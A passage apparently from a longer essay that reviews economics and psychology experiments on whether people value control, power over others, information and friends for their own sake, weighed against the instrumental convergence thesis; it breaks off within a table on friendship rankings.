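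The worthless German banknotes are weaker evidence than they seem of what people now want money for. A miser may enjoy knowing that he could buy a house, even if he never will. Inflation would destroy that enjoyment too, so he might burn his banknotes like everybody else. Lea and Webley report that Latin Americans who abandon a failing currency are eager for dollars, but this doesn't prove much either, because dollars still buy things.

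Someone who has run out of uses for money that still holds its value would be a more revealing case. An old man with no heirs, no causes to support and more money than he can spend before he dies has no instrumental reason to go without a comfortable chair to save money. If he does so anyway, he probably wants the money for itself or has never lost the habit of saving. To learn how he came to be that way, an observer would have to know how he had used his savings forty years earlier.

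## Power over others and control over one's own affairs

Old people whose money is no longer of any use to them are hard to find, but economists can easily create useless power in a laboratory. They give a participant control over a decision that cannot benefit her, offer to take that control away, and see whether she will pay to keep it. A person who wants power only as a means should pay nothing.

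Many people pay for power, though usually not much, and a sizeable minority pay to avoid having to decide. It is less clear what those who pay for power are buying, because the word covers several things that people may want for different reasons.

### An official, a potter and a violinist

A housing official who decides which of two strangers gets a flat has power over others, since she can affect what happens to them. Few people know her name, and her salary is the same whichever stranger she picks. A potter who works alone has control over her own outcomes, because she chooses her hours and designs, but she has no one to give orders to. A retired violinist whom everyone in his nursing home admires has status, as Anderson and colleagues use the word, but the staff decide when he eats and sleeps.

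Jobs often combine power over others, control over one's own work and status. A head chef gives orders, arranges her own day and enjoys a reputation, so she could want the job for any of these reasons. If she mainly wants control over her own work, she might be just as happy running a food van by herself.

The difference matters because the formal arguments for instrumental convergence are mostly about control. A potter with savings might score quite well on Turner and colleagues' measure of power, and commanding other people would raise her score only if it helped her get what she wants. People's stated values show a similar split. In Schwartz and Bardi's ranking, "choosing own goals" belongs to a type of value near the top, while power comes last.

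People can also want power over others either as a means or for itself. *Who wants Power?* (Gomez-Martinez and Herz, 2025) quotes the philosopher Bertrand Russell's 1938 description of two politicians. One enters politics to get certain measures enacted. The other wants personal success and adopts whatever programme seems most likely to bring it. They might give the same speeches for years, and we could tell them apart only when the voters turned against the measures. The second would then drop the measures to stay in office, while the first would have much less reason to want an office in which he could not pursue them.

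### Pricing the right to decide

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) found a way to measure how much people value the right to make a decision, apart from anything it brings them. Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2020) repeated the experiment and describe its two parts in detail in a paper with the same main title.

In the first part, one participant, the principal, starts with the right to decide, and another, the agent, may take it over. Whoever ends up with the right picks one of two projects and chooses an effort level from 0 to 100, which is the percentage chance that the project will succeed. In one version of the game, the two players earn these points:

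| Result | Principal | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| The principal's preferred project succeeds | 180 | 140 |
| The agent's preferred project succeeds | 140 | 180 |
| The chosen project fails | 100 | 100 |

The person who decides also loses points for the effort, equal to its square divided by 100. That is 16 points for an effort of 40 and 36 points for an effort of 60.

The principal also states the minimum effort for which she would hand the decision to the agent. If he chooses at least that much effort, he gets the right to decide, and otherwise she keeps it. Suppose a principal named Nadia cares only about her own average earnings. If she keeps the decision, her best effort is 40, which gives her a 40% chance of an extra 80 points. That chance is worth 32 points on average, and she pays 16 for the effort, so she can expect 116. If an agent takes over with an effort of 40, he will choose the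 project he prefers, which gives her a 40% chance of an extra 40 points. That chance is worth 16 on average, and she pays nothing for effort, so she can again expect 116.

Nadia should therefore set her minimum at 40. With a lower minimum, she might hand over the decision when she would do better to keep it, and with a higher one, she might keep it when she would do better to hand it over. Suppose she sets it at 60 instead. An agent who puts in that much effort gives her 124 points on average, so she seems to value 116 points with the decision as much as 124 points without it.

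But she might have chosen 60 for other reasons, such as enjoying a gamble. Keeping control is riskier, since it gives her 164 or 84 points after subtracting the points she spends on effort, whereas delegating gives her 140 or 100. To account for this, the second part of the experiment offers her the same payoffs as lotteries, in which nobody makes a decision. One lottery gives a 40% chance of 164 points and a 60% chance of 84, as if she had kept control. The other gives a 60% chance of 140 and a 40% chance of 100, as if she had delegated to an agent who only just met her minimum. Each lottery also pays another participant what the agent would have received.

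For each lottery, Nadia then states the smallest certain sum she would accept instead, which economists call the lottery's certainty equivalent. A computer draws a sum at random. She plays the lottery if the sum is lower than her figure and otherwise receives the sum, so she cannot gain by exaggerating.

If she gives figures of 116 and 124, the difference of 8 points, or about 7% of the first figure, is the intrinsic value of the decision right to her. She thought the two situations equally good when one of them let her decide, but she preferred the payoffs from delegating when nobody was deciding. If she had chosen 60 only because she enjoys gambling or cares how much the other person earns, her two figures would have been equal, because the same motive would have applied in the lottery.

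Bartling and colleagues found that the intrinsic value of decision rights was positive on average. Buffat and colleagues replicated the experiment with 210 participants, using the original instructions and software, and found no significant differences between their individual principals and the original ones. They also report that their main results held at both low and high stakes.

Some pairs of people played the principal together and discussed their choices in an online chat. Pairs who communicated well and agreed easily put much less intrinsic value on the right to decide than individuals did, often not significantly more than zero. Pairs who disagreed and were unhappy with how they made decisions put about twice as much value on it as individuals, and about five times as much as the pairs who got on well. Perhaps conflict makes people more reluctant to give up a decision. But the method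 treats any mismatch between the two parts as intrinsic value placed on deciding, and a pair that set its minimum carelessly after an argument may also have produced a mismatch.

### Betting on oneself

Nadia's decision affects both her own earnings and the agent's, so we can't tell from the experiment whether she values control or power. *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014) studied control by itself. Participants could bet either that they would answer a quiz question correctly or that a partner would, and they separately reported how likely they thought each was. Given these beliefs, participants would have bet on themselves in 56.4% of the decisions if they had only wanted to earn as much as possible. They actually did so in 64.9%.

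The average participant was willing to give up 8% to 15% of the expected earnings from the bets to keep control. Suppose a participant thinks she has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly and her partner has a 70% chance, and a correct answer pays $10. If she bets on herself, she gives up $1 out of an expected $7, or about 14%.

Overconfidence doesn't easily explain this, because Owens and colleagues compared people's bets with their own beliefs about their chances, mistaken or not. But people might understate their chances out of modesty. They might also enjoy being right more when they have money on it, so winning a bet on their own answer may give them pride as well as control.

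Participants also bet on their partners about 35% of the time. Someone who valued control above everything else would never have done this. They seem to have treated control as one good among several, which they would give up if keeping it cost them enough.

### Choosing between things one likes equally

Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026), in *Choosing (not) to choose*, designed an experiment in which having a choice had no practical benefit. They first looked for two lotteries that a participant liked equally. The first always gave a 25% chance of 600 points and a 75% chance of 1,600. The second gave an even chance of 600 points or a larger prize, which they varied over ten rounds to find when the participant began to prefer it to the first. Someone who cares only about the average payoff would like the two lotteries equally when the larger prize was 2,100 points.

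They then told her that one of the two lotteries would determine her pay, and that either she or an anonymous participant would choose which. Over ten more rounds, they varied the price of making the choice herself. In some rounds she would instead receive a bonus for choosing, so that she could also show if she disliked it. Since she liked the lotteries equally, a planner in her position would pay nothing to choose but would do so for any bonus.

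Of 1,422 participants, 53.8% were willing to pay to choose, 27.1% were willing to pay to let someone else choose, and 19.1% behaved like the planner. Those who wanted to choose would pay 14% of the lottery's average value, and those who wanted someone else to choose would pay 9%. Across all participants, the average was about 5% in favour of choosing.

Participants may have slightly preferred one lottery, which would make choosing useful, but this probably doesn't explain the full price. About half of them made highly consistent choices, so the researchers could be fairly sure which lotteries they liked equally. The average price among these people was 5.6%, while any remaining benefit from picking the better lottery was worth less than 1%. When some participants later chose between their two lotteries, they picked each about half the time.

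In another version of the experiment, a coin toss replaced the anonymous participant. The average price fell by half, although 46.7% of people would still pay. People may therefore have been paying partly to keep a stranger out of their affairs. Freundt and colleagues note that they can measure only the difference between choosing and delegating, so the price could reflect a dislike of handing over the choice as much as any pleasure in making it.

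Ferreira and colleagues, in *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, tried to separate three possible motives in France and Japan: a desire for independence from other people, for power, and for self-reliance, which presumably means wanting one's results to depend on oneself. To their surprise, only self-reliance had a significant effect in either country. It could explain why some people still paid to avoid the coin, but not why the price fell when the coin replaced a person. The tasks differed, and perhaps no single motive explains behaviour in both.

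The desire to choose does not seem limited to one culture. *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, by Freundt and Herz, found it to be widespread in nine countries, but with stark differences between them. Within a country, people who cared more about self-reliance and personal identity also cared more about choosing for themselves.

People also value freedom on behalf of others. *Freedom counts* (2025) asked 4,902 people in ten countries to compare, as spectators, sets of options for other people. An overwhelming majority attached intrinsic value to freedom, and most judged how much freedom a set gave by the number of options in it. By contrast, Kreps's formula for menus gives no weight to options that nobody will ever pick.

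### Paying to decide for strangers

None of this shows whether anyone would pay to be the housing official. Gomez-Martinez and Herz tested this by asking participants to divide points between two strangers. In one division, each stranger got 2,000 points. In the other, one stranger got 3,000, and the researchers adjusted the second stranger's amount until the participant thought the two divisions equally good. A participant who cared only about the total would judge them equal when the second stranger got 1,000. The most common answer was 2,000, which left neither stranger with less than in the equal division.

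They then matched her with two new strangers and offered her the same two divisions. She could pay to choose the division herself or let another participant choose. Apart from this price, her own pay was the same either way. She had no preference between the divisions, and she could not gain status by choosing because she did so in private. An intrinsic desire for power was therefore the most likely reason for her to pay.

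They recruited 1,800 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Poland, Portugal and Mexico, and found a pair of equally good divisions for 1,514 of them. Of these, 41.4% would pay to keep the decision, 39.8% would pay nothing either way, and 18.8% would pay to avoid it. Those who would pay to keep it would give up an average of 163.5 of their 2,000 points, or about 14 pence out of £1.67. The average over all participants was about 4 pence. These sums are small, but so was the power on offer, which was to choose between two divisions for people the participant would never meet.

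The results were similar among the two thirds of participants who made fully consistent choices in the first step. About 45% of them would pay nothing either way, slightly more than in the whole group, as we would expect if some of the others paid by mistake.

Pikulina and Tergiman's *Preferences for Power* had earlier shown that a substantial fraction of people accept lower pay in exchange for power over others. How much they valued power depended on how much discretion it gave them, and they valued it more when they determined others' outcomes directly. Gomez-Martinez and Herz note that players in this earlier game always had some influence and could only gain more, whereas participants in their own experiment chose between having power and having none. Together, the two studies are good evidence that some people want power for itself. Ferreira and colleagues found no significant desire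 for it, perhaps because a preference worth a few pence is easy to miss when people's own earnings are also at stake.

The people who paid for power also put less weight on equality when dividing points, thought less well of democracy, and had more favourable views of rule by the army or by a strong leader who can ignore parliament. Gomez-Martinez and Herz found these links even after allowing for age, income, education and personality, but they cannot show whether the taste for power led to the opinions.

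If people with this taste are also more likely to seek office, then politicians and executives are a misleading sample of humanity. A ruler who clings to office after achieving everything he campaigned for may simply like having power, in which case his behavior is weak evidence that capable planners in general seek it. Gomez-Martinez and Herz did not study officeholders, so this is a conjecture, but it is a reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from the lives of the powerful.

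### People who would rather not decide

The 18.8% who paid to avoid deciding for strangers count against the simple view that people seek power. Researchers use the term responsibility aversion for being more reluctant to make decisions that affect other people than to make decisions for oneself. For example, a woman who happily chooses her own pension fund but refuses to choose one for her sister is responsibility-averse.

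The figure of 18.8% does not by itself show that people are responsibility-averse. In the experiment by Freundt and colleagues, an even larger share, 27.1%, paid to avoid decisions that affected only themselves. The two groups faced different tasks, one with risky lotteries and the other with fixed payments, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but they suggest that some people dislike making decisions regardless of who is affected. Some may also like to leave things to chance. Freundt and colleagues accept that this could explain why people gave their choices away, since an unknown stranger's choice is a little like a random draw.

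Outside the laboratory, people may also delegate to escape blame. Suppose a head teacher has to dismiss one of two popular teachers and asks a committee to choose. She gives up power but keeps the goodwill of her staff, which will help her with whatever she wants to do next. She has sensibly exchanged one generic means for another, much as Rosa gave up easy access to her savings to protect her son's school fees. So a person who turns down power may still be planning.

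Blame is a less likely explanation for the 18.8%, because nobody was watching them. They may have felt guilty about choosing between strangers, even when they thought both divisions equally good, or they may have found the decision tiresome. People who feel this way find power unpleasant in itself, so they need a good enough reason to take it on. Thorstad's distinction between power being useful and people pursuing it applies to them.

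### Why people would pay for useless control

These experiments tested whether people still want control when it is useless to them, and many did. The 41.4% who paid to decide for strangers and the 53.8% who paid to choose between lotteries had nothing to gain by it, so serving their other goals can't be why they paid. That weakens the reason premise. If people will pay for useless control, then some of the effort they put into gaining useful control probably also comes from wanting control for its own sake.

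The source could be an evolved drive, or a learned attachment like the one Mill described in people who come to love money. It could also be a rule of thumb. A participant who has often regretted letting others decide for her may have learned to keep control of her decisions, and may not have stopped to ask whether this one mattered when only pence were at stake. If so, she would be making a mistake in the laboratory by following a habit that is useful elsewhere.

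But the researchers deliberately made control useless, so the experiments measured only what people would pay for it without a practical reason to want it. The results therefore do not show that people never seek control as a means. Gomez-Martinez and Herz acknowledge that they cannot compare how strongly people want power for its own sake and as a means, and they treat its instrumental value as undisputed.

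A tenant might buy the flat she has been renting so that no landlord can evict her, and also because she likes being able to paint the walls without asking. If she would pay 5% more than the flat is worth to her as a secure home, she values control for its own sake, but nearly all of what she pays is for security. An experiment that used a trivial decision would measure only the extra 5%, because her security wouldn't be at stake, and she would appear to want control purely for itself.

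The laboratory prices don't establish that the real proportion is close to this. It could be much higher for someone who has spent years under a controlling employer, and zero for the planner who paid nothing. To find out, an experimenter would have to give the same people decisions of varying importance to them and measure how much more they would pay to keep control of the most important ones.

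## Seeking knowledge and refusing it

An experimenter cannot tell whether someone pays too much for control without knowing what that control is worth to them as a means to other goals, which is hard to measure. The value of information is easier to calculate, because decision theory gives an exact figure for what a piece of information should be worth to a planner. If the information is free, that figure is never negative. Yet people sometimes give up money to avoid learning something, and at other times they pay for facts they cannot use.

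### What a forecast is worth

Tomas is about to walk to a client, and the chance of rain is 0.3. He rates the nuisance of carrying an umbrella at 1 and of getting wet at 5. Without a forecast, he should carry the umbrella, because leaving it at home gives an average nuisance of 0.3 × 5, or 1.5. With a perfect forecast, he would carry it only on wet days, for an average nuisance of 0.3 × 1, or 0.3. The forecast is therefore worth 1 − 0.3, or 0.7, to him.

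A less reliable forecast is worth less. Suppose it is right 80% of the time, whether or not it rains. Tomas will hear "rain" on 38% of days and carry the umbrella. On the other days the chance of rain is below 10%, so he can leave it at home, and his average cost is 0.68. If the forecast is right only 60% of the time, the chance of rain is still 22% after he hears "dry". He should carry the umbrella whenever the chance is above 20%, so he will carry it whatever he hears. This forecast is worth nothing to him, but it does no harm, because he can ignore it.

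The statisticians David Blackwell and I. J. Good proved general results of this kind. Good showed in 1967 that, under the standard theory of rational choice, a consistent agent always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. According to Torsell's *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024), Frank Ramsey had anticipated this result in an unpublished note, and Janina Hosiasson had done so in a 1931 paper.

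The proof holds whether Tomas is protecting a suit or trying not to catch cold before a concert. This makes free information one of the best candidates for a generic means, as Tarsney also thought. But how useful a fact is depends on the person's goals. If Tomas hardly minded the rain, and counted getting wet as a loss of only 0.5, he would never carry an umbrella, so even a perfect forecast would be useless to him.

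The result also depends on three assumptions about the person:

- His beliefs have no effect on how he feels.
- Nobody else changes their behaviour because of what he knows.
- He will act sensibly on what he learns.

Bostrom named the first two conditions when he discussed why people might value ignorance. Others are more technical. *Can free evidence be bad* shows that, on the plausible existing theories, the result does not extend to agents whose beliefs are too vague to give exact probabilities. Trimmer, McElreath and colleagues observe in *The Zoo of Models of Deliberate Ignorance* that standard economic models cannot produce deliberate ignorance in any meaningful way, since someone who could look at the data privately, at no cost, and process them perfectly would have no reason not to look. So when a person refuses a free fact, at least one assumption has failed, and whether the refusal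 counts against the instrumental convergence thesis depends on which one.

### News that hurts

People fail to learn things for many ordinary reasons, such as lack of time. The review *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017) counts a refusal as active avoidance only if the person knows the information exists and would turn it down even if it were free. Skipping an expensive medical test may therefore not count, because the person may only be saving money.

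The economists Ananda Ganguly and Joshua Tasoff tested whether people would give up money to avoid a medical test result. They recruited 194 sexually active people aged 18 to 25, drew their blood and taught them about the two types of herpes simplex virus, according to Claremont Graduate University (2014). Both types are incurable, but most participants thought type 2 was more serious. Golman and colleagues report that 5% of participants gave up $10 to avoid learning their result for type 1, and 16% did so for type 2. *Fantasy and Dread*, the paper on the study, concludes that people avoid information more when the possible outcome is worse.

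Other figures are harder to interpret. In a survey of more than 2,200 people at high risk of HIV, 18% of those who had taken a test never went back for the result. Only 23% of them said they were afraid of the result, or about 4% of everyone who took the test. The rest may have been busy, or may not have wanted to say so.

Huntington's disease gives people a much stronger reason for dread. This inherited disorder of the nervous system usually appears in early middle age, has no cure and leads to death about 20 years later. A person with one affected parent has a 50% chance of having inherited it, and since 1993 a blood test has been able to show for certain whether they have. *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2013) used a study that followed 1,001 people at risk in the United States and Canada for about ten years. None had taken the test before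 joining, and fewer than 10% took it during the study.

The result would have helped them plan. People who knew they carried the gene were more than twice as likely to retire as people who knew they did not. Those who hadn't taken the test retired at the same rate as people without the gene, even if their symptoms suggested a 90% chance or more that they had it. Many also seemed unreasonably hopeful. Among untested people whose examiner was at least 99% sure that they had the disease, the average estimate of that chance was 52%, and 11% thought there was no chance. Some may not have chosen this optimism, since Huntington's can itself impair awareness, the subject of *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease*.

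Oster and colleagues explain these findings with a model in which people enjoy or dread the future in advance, and can believe what they like about it until they take the test. Here is a simplified example with invented numbers. Lena's father has Huntington's. If she doesn't carry the gene, the test makes little difference to her, because she will be hopeful and plan for a long life either way. If she does carry it, staying untested gives her years of hope, a benefit of 4, but leads her to plan badly, a harm of 5. The test therefore leaves her better off by 1 if she is a carrier. Taking it is also some trouble, which counts as a loss of 0.7.

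At a 50% risk, the test is worth 0.5 on average, so Lena should refuse it. If symptoms raise her risk to 90%, it is worth 0.9 and she should take it. If hope were worth 6 to her instead of 4, she should never take it. But if she had no feelings about the future, the test would be worth 2.5 at a 50% risk, and she should take it at once. The example matches the study in one important respect, since people with clearer signs of the disease were more likely to take the test.

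On this account Lena isn't making a mistake. She wants peace of mind for its own sake, and the information would take it away. But this explanation may be too convenient, because we could explain any refusal by supposing that the person would have found the news unbearable, so it needs to predict when people will refuse. If people weigh dread against usefulness, far more of them should want a test when they can act on the result. Golman and colleagues describe a study by Yaniv and colleagues in which between 33% and 47% of people wanted a test for an untreatable condition, and between 80% and 93% wanted it when there was a treatment. Real testing rates show a similar contrast, with about 60% of people with a family history of breast or ovarian cancer taking a genetic test.

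Some people avoid information that could save them. Golman and colleagues cite a study in which women whose breast cancer symptoms were getting worse waited longer to see a doctor than women whose symptoms were steady or disappearing. People can also be wrong about how they will feel. After bowel surgery, patients whose operation was irreversible became happier over six months, until they were about as happy as the general population, while patients whose operation might be reversed became steadily more miserable. This suggests that someone who avoids bad news to protect her happiness may be prolonging an uncertainty that is worse than the news.

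Investors also avoid information that is much less frightening. They check their retirement accounts less often when the market has fallen than when it has risen, which economists call the ostrich effect. This could be sensible for people who know they tend to panic and sell at the wrong time. But on weekends, when balances can't change because the market is closed, investors who had already looked were more likely to look again if the market had gone up. They could learn nothing new from the second look, so it had no instrumental purpose. Golman and colleagues think they were savouring the gains.

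### Questions people would rather leave unanswered

Refusals are also common outside medicine. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero (2017), in *Cassandra’s Regret*, interviewed representative samples of 1,016 adults in Germany and 1,002 in Spain. They asked whether people would want to know the answers to ten questions. These are some of the German results:

| Question | Would not want to know |
|---|---|
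| When will your partner die? | 89.5% |
| When will you die? | 87.7% |
| Will your new marriage end in divorce? | 86.5% |
| How did the football match you have recorded end? | 76.9% |
| What are you getting for Christmas? | 59.6% |
| Is there life after death? | 56.9% |
| Is the sapphire you bought abroad genuine? | 48.6% |
| What sex is your unborn child? | 40.3% |

Only 1.1% of the Germans and 0.6% of the Spaniards wanted to know the answer to every question. Knowing the date of one's death would help with almost any plan, such as how much to save or when to retire, so these responses seem to count against the idea that people want information as a means to other goals.

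The list is not a representative sample of facts, however, because Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero deliberately left out questions where knowing seemed to have only good consequences, such as next week's winning lottery numbers. Several of the remaining questions are about surprises. Someone who refuses to hear the score of a match before watching it gives up nothing useful, since he will know the result in two hours and would enjoy the match less if he knew it now.

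For the grimmer questions, Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero propose that people choose the option whose worst possible regret is smaller. In one example, a 50-year-old expects that learning of an early death would lower his satisfaction with life by 50, an average lifespan would leave it unchanged, and a long life would raise it by 20. Because 50 is more than 20, he refuses to know, however unlikely an early death is. A planner would weigh each change by its probability. If the chance of an early death were 20% and of a long life 60%, knowing would raise his satisfaction by an average of 2 (−10 + 12), so he should ask.

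If this theory is right, some refusals do not fit the thesis even after allowing for people's feelings. The evidence for the theory is modest. As it predicts, people who avoid risky gambles more often refused to know on all ten questions, but only by about 4 percentage points on average. Weighing dread against usefulness could also explain many of the same answers.

### Ignorance that other people can see

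If other people respond to what someone knows, learning a fact can make her worse off even if she has no feelings about it. For example, a farmer wants to insure against drought, and an insurer is willing to cover him for a premium. If both learned for certain whether a drought was coming, one of them would back out, and the farmer could no longer share his risk. Both therefore have a reason to refuse the forecast until they have signed the contract.

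Poulsen and Roos tested this kind of ignorance in a bargaining experiment, which Golman and colleagues describe. Two players each demand a share of a sum of money. If their demands add up to more than the whole sum, neither gets anything. The first player makes a demand, and the second chooses whether to see it before replying. If the second sees that the first has asked for 90%, she can do no better than ask for 10%. Knowing this, the first player has good reason to be greedy. If the second has publicly refused to look, the first can't take advantage of her, and asking for half is the obvious choice.

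After some practice, more than 80% of second players chose not to look. When their choice was private, so that ignorance could not influence the first player, more than 80% chose to look. People wanted the information when it helped them and refused it when it hurt them, as the reason premise predicts. Neither curiosity nor a general dislike of knowing would explain this reversal.

### Not trusting oneself with the facts

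The third assumption fails when a person expects to respond badly to what she learns. In an experiment by Huck and colleagues, participants did tedious tasks for either €1 or €0.10 each. When they could choose whether to learn their rate before starting, 31.6% chose not to. This group worked as hard as people who knew they were on the high rate, and harder than people who knew they were on the low one. Some said they had worried the low rate would discourage them.

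Golman and colleagues regard this as an effective strategy because it kept people motivated. But someone earning €0.10 for a dull task might have been better off doing less of it. The participants may have protected their motivation in a way that worked against their own goals.

Refusing to know can also protect people from their own consciences. In a game by the psychologists and economists Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), one player chooses between two options that determine how many points she and a silent partner get. She knows her own points, but her partner's depend on which of two situations they are in:

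| | Situation 1 | Situation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 6 for her, 1 for her partner | 6 for her, 5 for her partner |
| Option B | 5 for her, 5 for her partner | 5 for her, 1 for her partner |

Players could find out, privately and for free, how many points each option would give their partner, but only 56% did. More players chose the option that was better for themselves than in a version that showed them the partner's points automatically.

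Suppose the two situations are equally likely. A player who cares about her partner's points as much as her own should choose A if she doesn't look, which gives the pair 9 points on average. If she looks, she can choose B in situation 1 and A in situation 2, which raises the average by 1.5 points to 10.5. A player who cares only about herself will choose A whether or not she looks, so she gains nothing by looking, but she has no reason to avoid it.

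Neither of these players would pay to stay ignorant, but Grossman and van der Weele found that some people who chose selfishly would. They also found that more people wanted to see the answer after deciding than before, when it could still have affected their choice. These people seem to have wanted both the extra point and a good opinion of themselves, and knowing could have forced them to choose between the two.

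Many later experiments have used versions of this game. In *Ignorance by choice*, Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023) combined 56 treatment effects from 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. They found that 40% of participants avoided easily available information about how their actions affected others, and that this avoidance reduced altruistic behaviour by 15.6 percentage points, according to a passage quoted in Earth Notes' *General Bibliography*.

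This case is more awkward for the thesis than Lena's. She avoids a fact that would make her miserable, whereas these players avoid a fact they would need if they wanted to help their partners. One can still call their ignorance a means, since it lets them keep both the point and their self-respect. But it works only if they don't think too hard about why they didn't look. An agent that understood its own motives could not fool itself this way, so a better planner would gain less by refusing to look.

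### Paying for facts that cannot help

People can also want information that is useless to them. In an experiment by Eliaz and Schotter (2010), participants had to make a decision without knowing which of several situations they were in. The same choice was best in all of them, so finding out could not improve their decision, yet they were willing to pay to know. Golman and colleagues suggest that this reflects inherent curiosity.

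Ganguly and Tasoff found something similar with lotteries in *Fantasy and Dread*. Participants could learn either immediately or later whether they had won, and the information was useless for any decision. The larger the prize, the more likely they were to pay to find out early. The refusals of herpes results may have the same cause. If people enjoy looking forward to good outcomes and dread bad ones, they should want to hear good news early and put off hearing bad news.

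However, anticipation can't fully explain curiosity, because Eliaz and Schotter's participants had no obvious good news to enjoy. Golman and colleagues also cite evidence that curiosity can lead people to seek information even when they expect to feel worse for having it. The sapphire in the German survey may be another example. It cost €2,000, the buyer couldn't return it, and a test cost €50, but 51.4% would have it tested. Some of them might have been thinking of selling or insuring the stone, but others probably couldn't bear not knowing.

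These cases weaken the reason premise in the same way that paying for useless control does. They fit Arbital's account of curiosity as an evolved drive, but they could also come from a habit of looking things up whenever it is easy, which probably serves people well in ordinary life.

People also prefer information that agrees with what they already think, which is harder to defend. In one study, managers from German firms each formed an opinion on whether a company should relocate, then joined a group of five that could ask for more arguments on either side. Every group asked for more arguments for the majority's view than against it, and the imbalance was greatest in unanimous groups. By the reasoning behind Tomas's forecast, they should have wanted the arguments most likely to change their decision, which in a unanimous group were those on the other side.

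Scherer and colleagues found that this preference was just as strong among people who had picked at random between two paintings they could not see, so pride in a considered judgement doesn't explain it. Perhaps people simply like to be right.

### How strong a counterexample avoidance is

Golman and colleagues review information avoidance, but they accept that people look for useful information in countless situations. Even the experiments on avoidance show this. More than four in five of Ganguly and Tasoff's participants did not give up $10 to avoid learning their test result for the more frightening virus, and most people in Vu and colleagues' analysis looked at how their choices would affect others. The minorities who avoided information count only a little against the pursuit claim.

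Testing for Huntington's disease is the more serious exception, because more than nine in ten people refused a test that could have helped them plan their lives. But the disease had no cure and a bad result could cause great misery, and more people wanted tests when they could act on the results. Refusals of this kind show that people weigh usefulness against other things they want, not that they are indifferent to it.

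The refusals also depend on traits that a planner need not have. Lena dreads bad news, the people on an unknown wage did not trust their own motivation, and some of Dana and colleagues' players wanted to avoid guilt. An agent without these traits would have fewer reasons to turn down free information, so it could fit the thesis better than people do. Ignorance that influences others, as in Poulsen and Roos's game, is an exception because it would benefit any agent that bargains with others who can see what it knows.

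This defence weakens the argument from human behaviour. If people's refusals tell us little about other agents because they come from human feelings, then the part of their learning that comes from human curiosity tells us little too. The remaining evidence is that people's interest in a fact changes with its usefulness, as it did in the bargaining game and when a condition became treatable. Yaniv and colleagues' figures probably overestimate how many people would take a real test, because more people typically accept a hypothetical test than a real one, as Oster and colleagues note. The difference between treatable and untreatable conditions is more informative than either figure alone, because curiosity by itself would not explain why interest in a test roughly doubles when a treatment exists.

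A fair estimate of how often people refuse useful information would have to include ordinary facts, such as when the pharmacy closes or which platform the train leaves from. But researchers have chosen to study frightening, embarrassing or surprising facts, which they had reason to expect some people would refuse to learn.

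## Friends as allies

Allies are useful for a very wide range of goals. Someone with good friends can borrow a van, hear about a job, get through an illness or win an argument with the neighbours. But allies expect help in return, so she can't ignore them as easily as a fact that turns out to be useless. Allies benefit her because she lives among people whose help or opposition matters. An agent far stronger than everyone around it would have less use for allies.

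Friendship is common in human societies, so the pattern premise looks fairly safe. The reason premise is harder to defend. *Friendship and the Banker's Paradox* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1996) reports that many people become angry when they first hear the claim that friendship is only an exchange of favours.

### The banker's paradox

Bankers have limited money to lend and want it back, so they prefer borrowers who are likely to repay. These are mostly people who don't badly need a loan. Tooby and Cosmides call this the banker's paradox and argue that our ancestors faced the same problem when deciding whom to help. A hunter with a broken leg needed food more than anyone else in the camp, but he was less likely than the others to live long enough to repay the help. Natural selection might therefore have favoured people who abandoned him.

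People in some kinds of trouble are still good risks. Holding out a branch to a drowning man takes little effort, and he will be as useful as ever once he is rescued. Nursing someone through a dangerous illness takes months and may fail, so the helper needs a stronger reason.

Tooby and Cosmides think people often care for a sick person because that person would be hard to replace. In an example with invented numbers, Abel gives Ruth meat worth 10 to her over a year, but other hunters would give her 9 if he died. Dina is the only person in the camp who can treat fevers, which is worth 6 to Ruth, and without Dina she would have to use remedies worth 1. Ruth would lose 5 if Dina died but only 1 if Abel did. If nursing either of them back to health takes effort worth 3, Ruth does better to nurse Dina but not Abel, even though Abel gives her more.

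If this is right, people benefit from becoming irreplaceable to someone before trouble comes. Tooby and Cosmides expect people to want to be valued for what is distinctive about them, to develop skills their companions lack, and to feel jealous when someone with similar talents joins the group. They supported this with everyday observation and said they knew of no experiments on these traits.

They also think that being valued can build on itself. If Ruth's death would be a great loss to Dina, she has a strong interest in keeping Ruth alive. That makes Dina more valuable to Ruth, which gives Ruth more reason to protect her, and so on. A weak preference could grow into a powerful friendship this way.

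But in good times a devoted friend and a fair-weather friend behave much alike, and the surest way to tell them apart is to need help. Tooby and Cosmides suggest that some people with many warm acquaintances feel lonely because their lives are so safe that they have never found out who would help them.

### Ranking friends by how they rank us

DeScioli and Kurzban (2009) propose in *The Alliance Hypothesis for Human Friendship* that friendship evolved partly because it gave people supporters in quarrels. They argue that the outcome of a conflict usually depends on how many supporters each side can gather, and that it is too late to look for supporters once the conflict has started.

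The simplest model is a game in which each of three players names one of the others. If two players name each other, they get half a point each and the third loses a point. Otherwise nobody gets anything. In this game nobody can help one player without hurting another, whereas two people who trade can both gain without harming anyone.

A friend's support depends on his other friendships. Suppose Carla falls out with Denise, and Ben is friends with both. If he wants to keep his own supporters, he should side with whichever of them is more likely to side with him in future. Carla can't count on him if he is closer to Denise, however kind or clever he is. Emil, who ranks Carla above everyone else, will back her against anybody. Carla should rank her friends partly by how highly they rank her. She should also keep her ranking to herself, since a friend who learned that he ranked eighth might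 shift his loyalty.

Another way to choose sides is to join whoever seems likely to win. Spotted hyenas do this, always supporting the higher-ranking fighter. People who chose friends this way would favour the powerful and popular.

DeScioli and Kurzban tested these ideas on 54 students at the University of Pennsylvania, 49 people in a Philadelphia park and 182 people online. Participants ranked their ten best friends, leaving out relatives and romantic partners, and estimated where each friend would rank them. They also answered questions based on rival theories. If friendship is a kind of trade, our best friends should be those who provide the most benefits. If it grows out of familiarity or similarity, they should be the people we see most often or who are most like us.

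The table gives the average correlation between each answer and how highly the participant ranked the friend, where 1 would be a perfect match:

| Participant's report about the friend | Students | Park | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| How highly the friend ranks the participant | .71 | .50 | .68 |
| Sharing secrets | .60 | .40 | .64 |
| Similarity | .55 | .39 | .53 |
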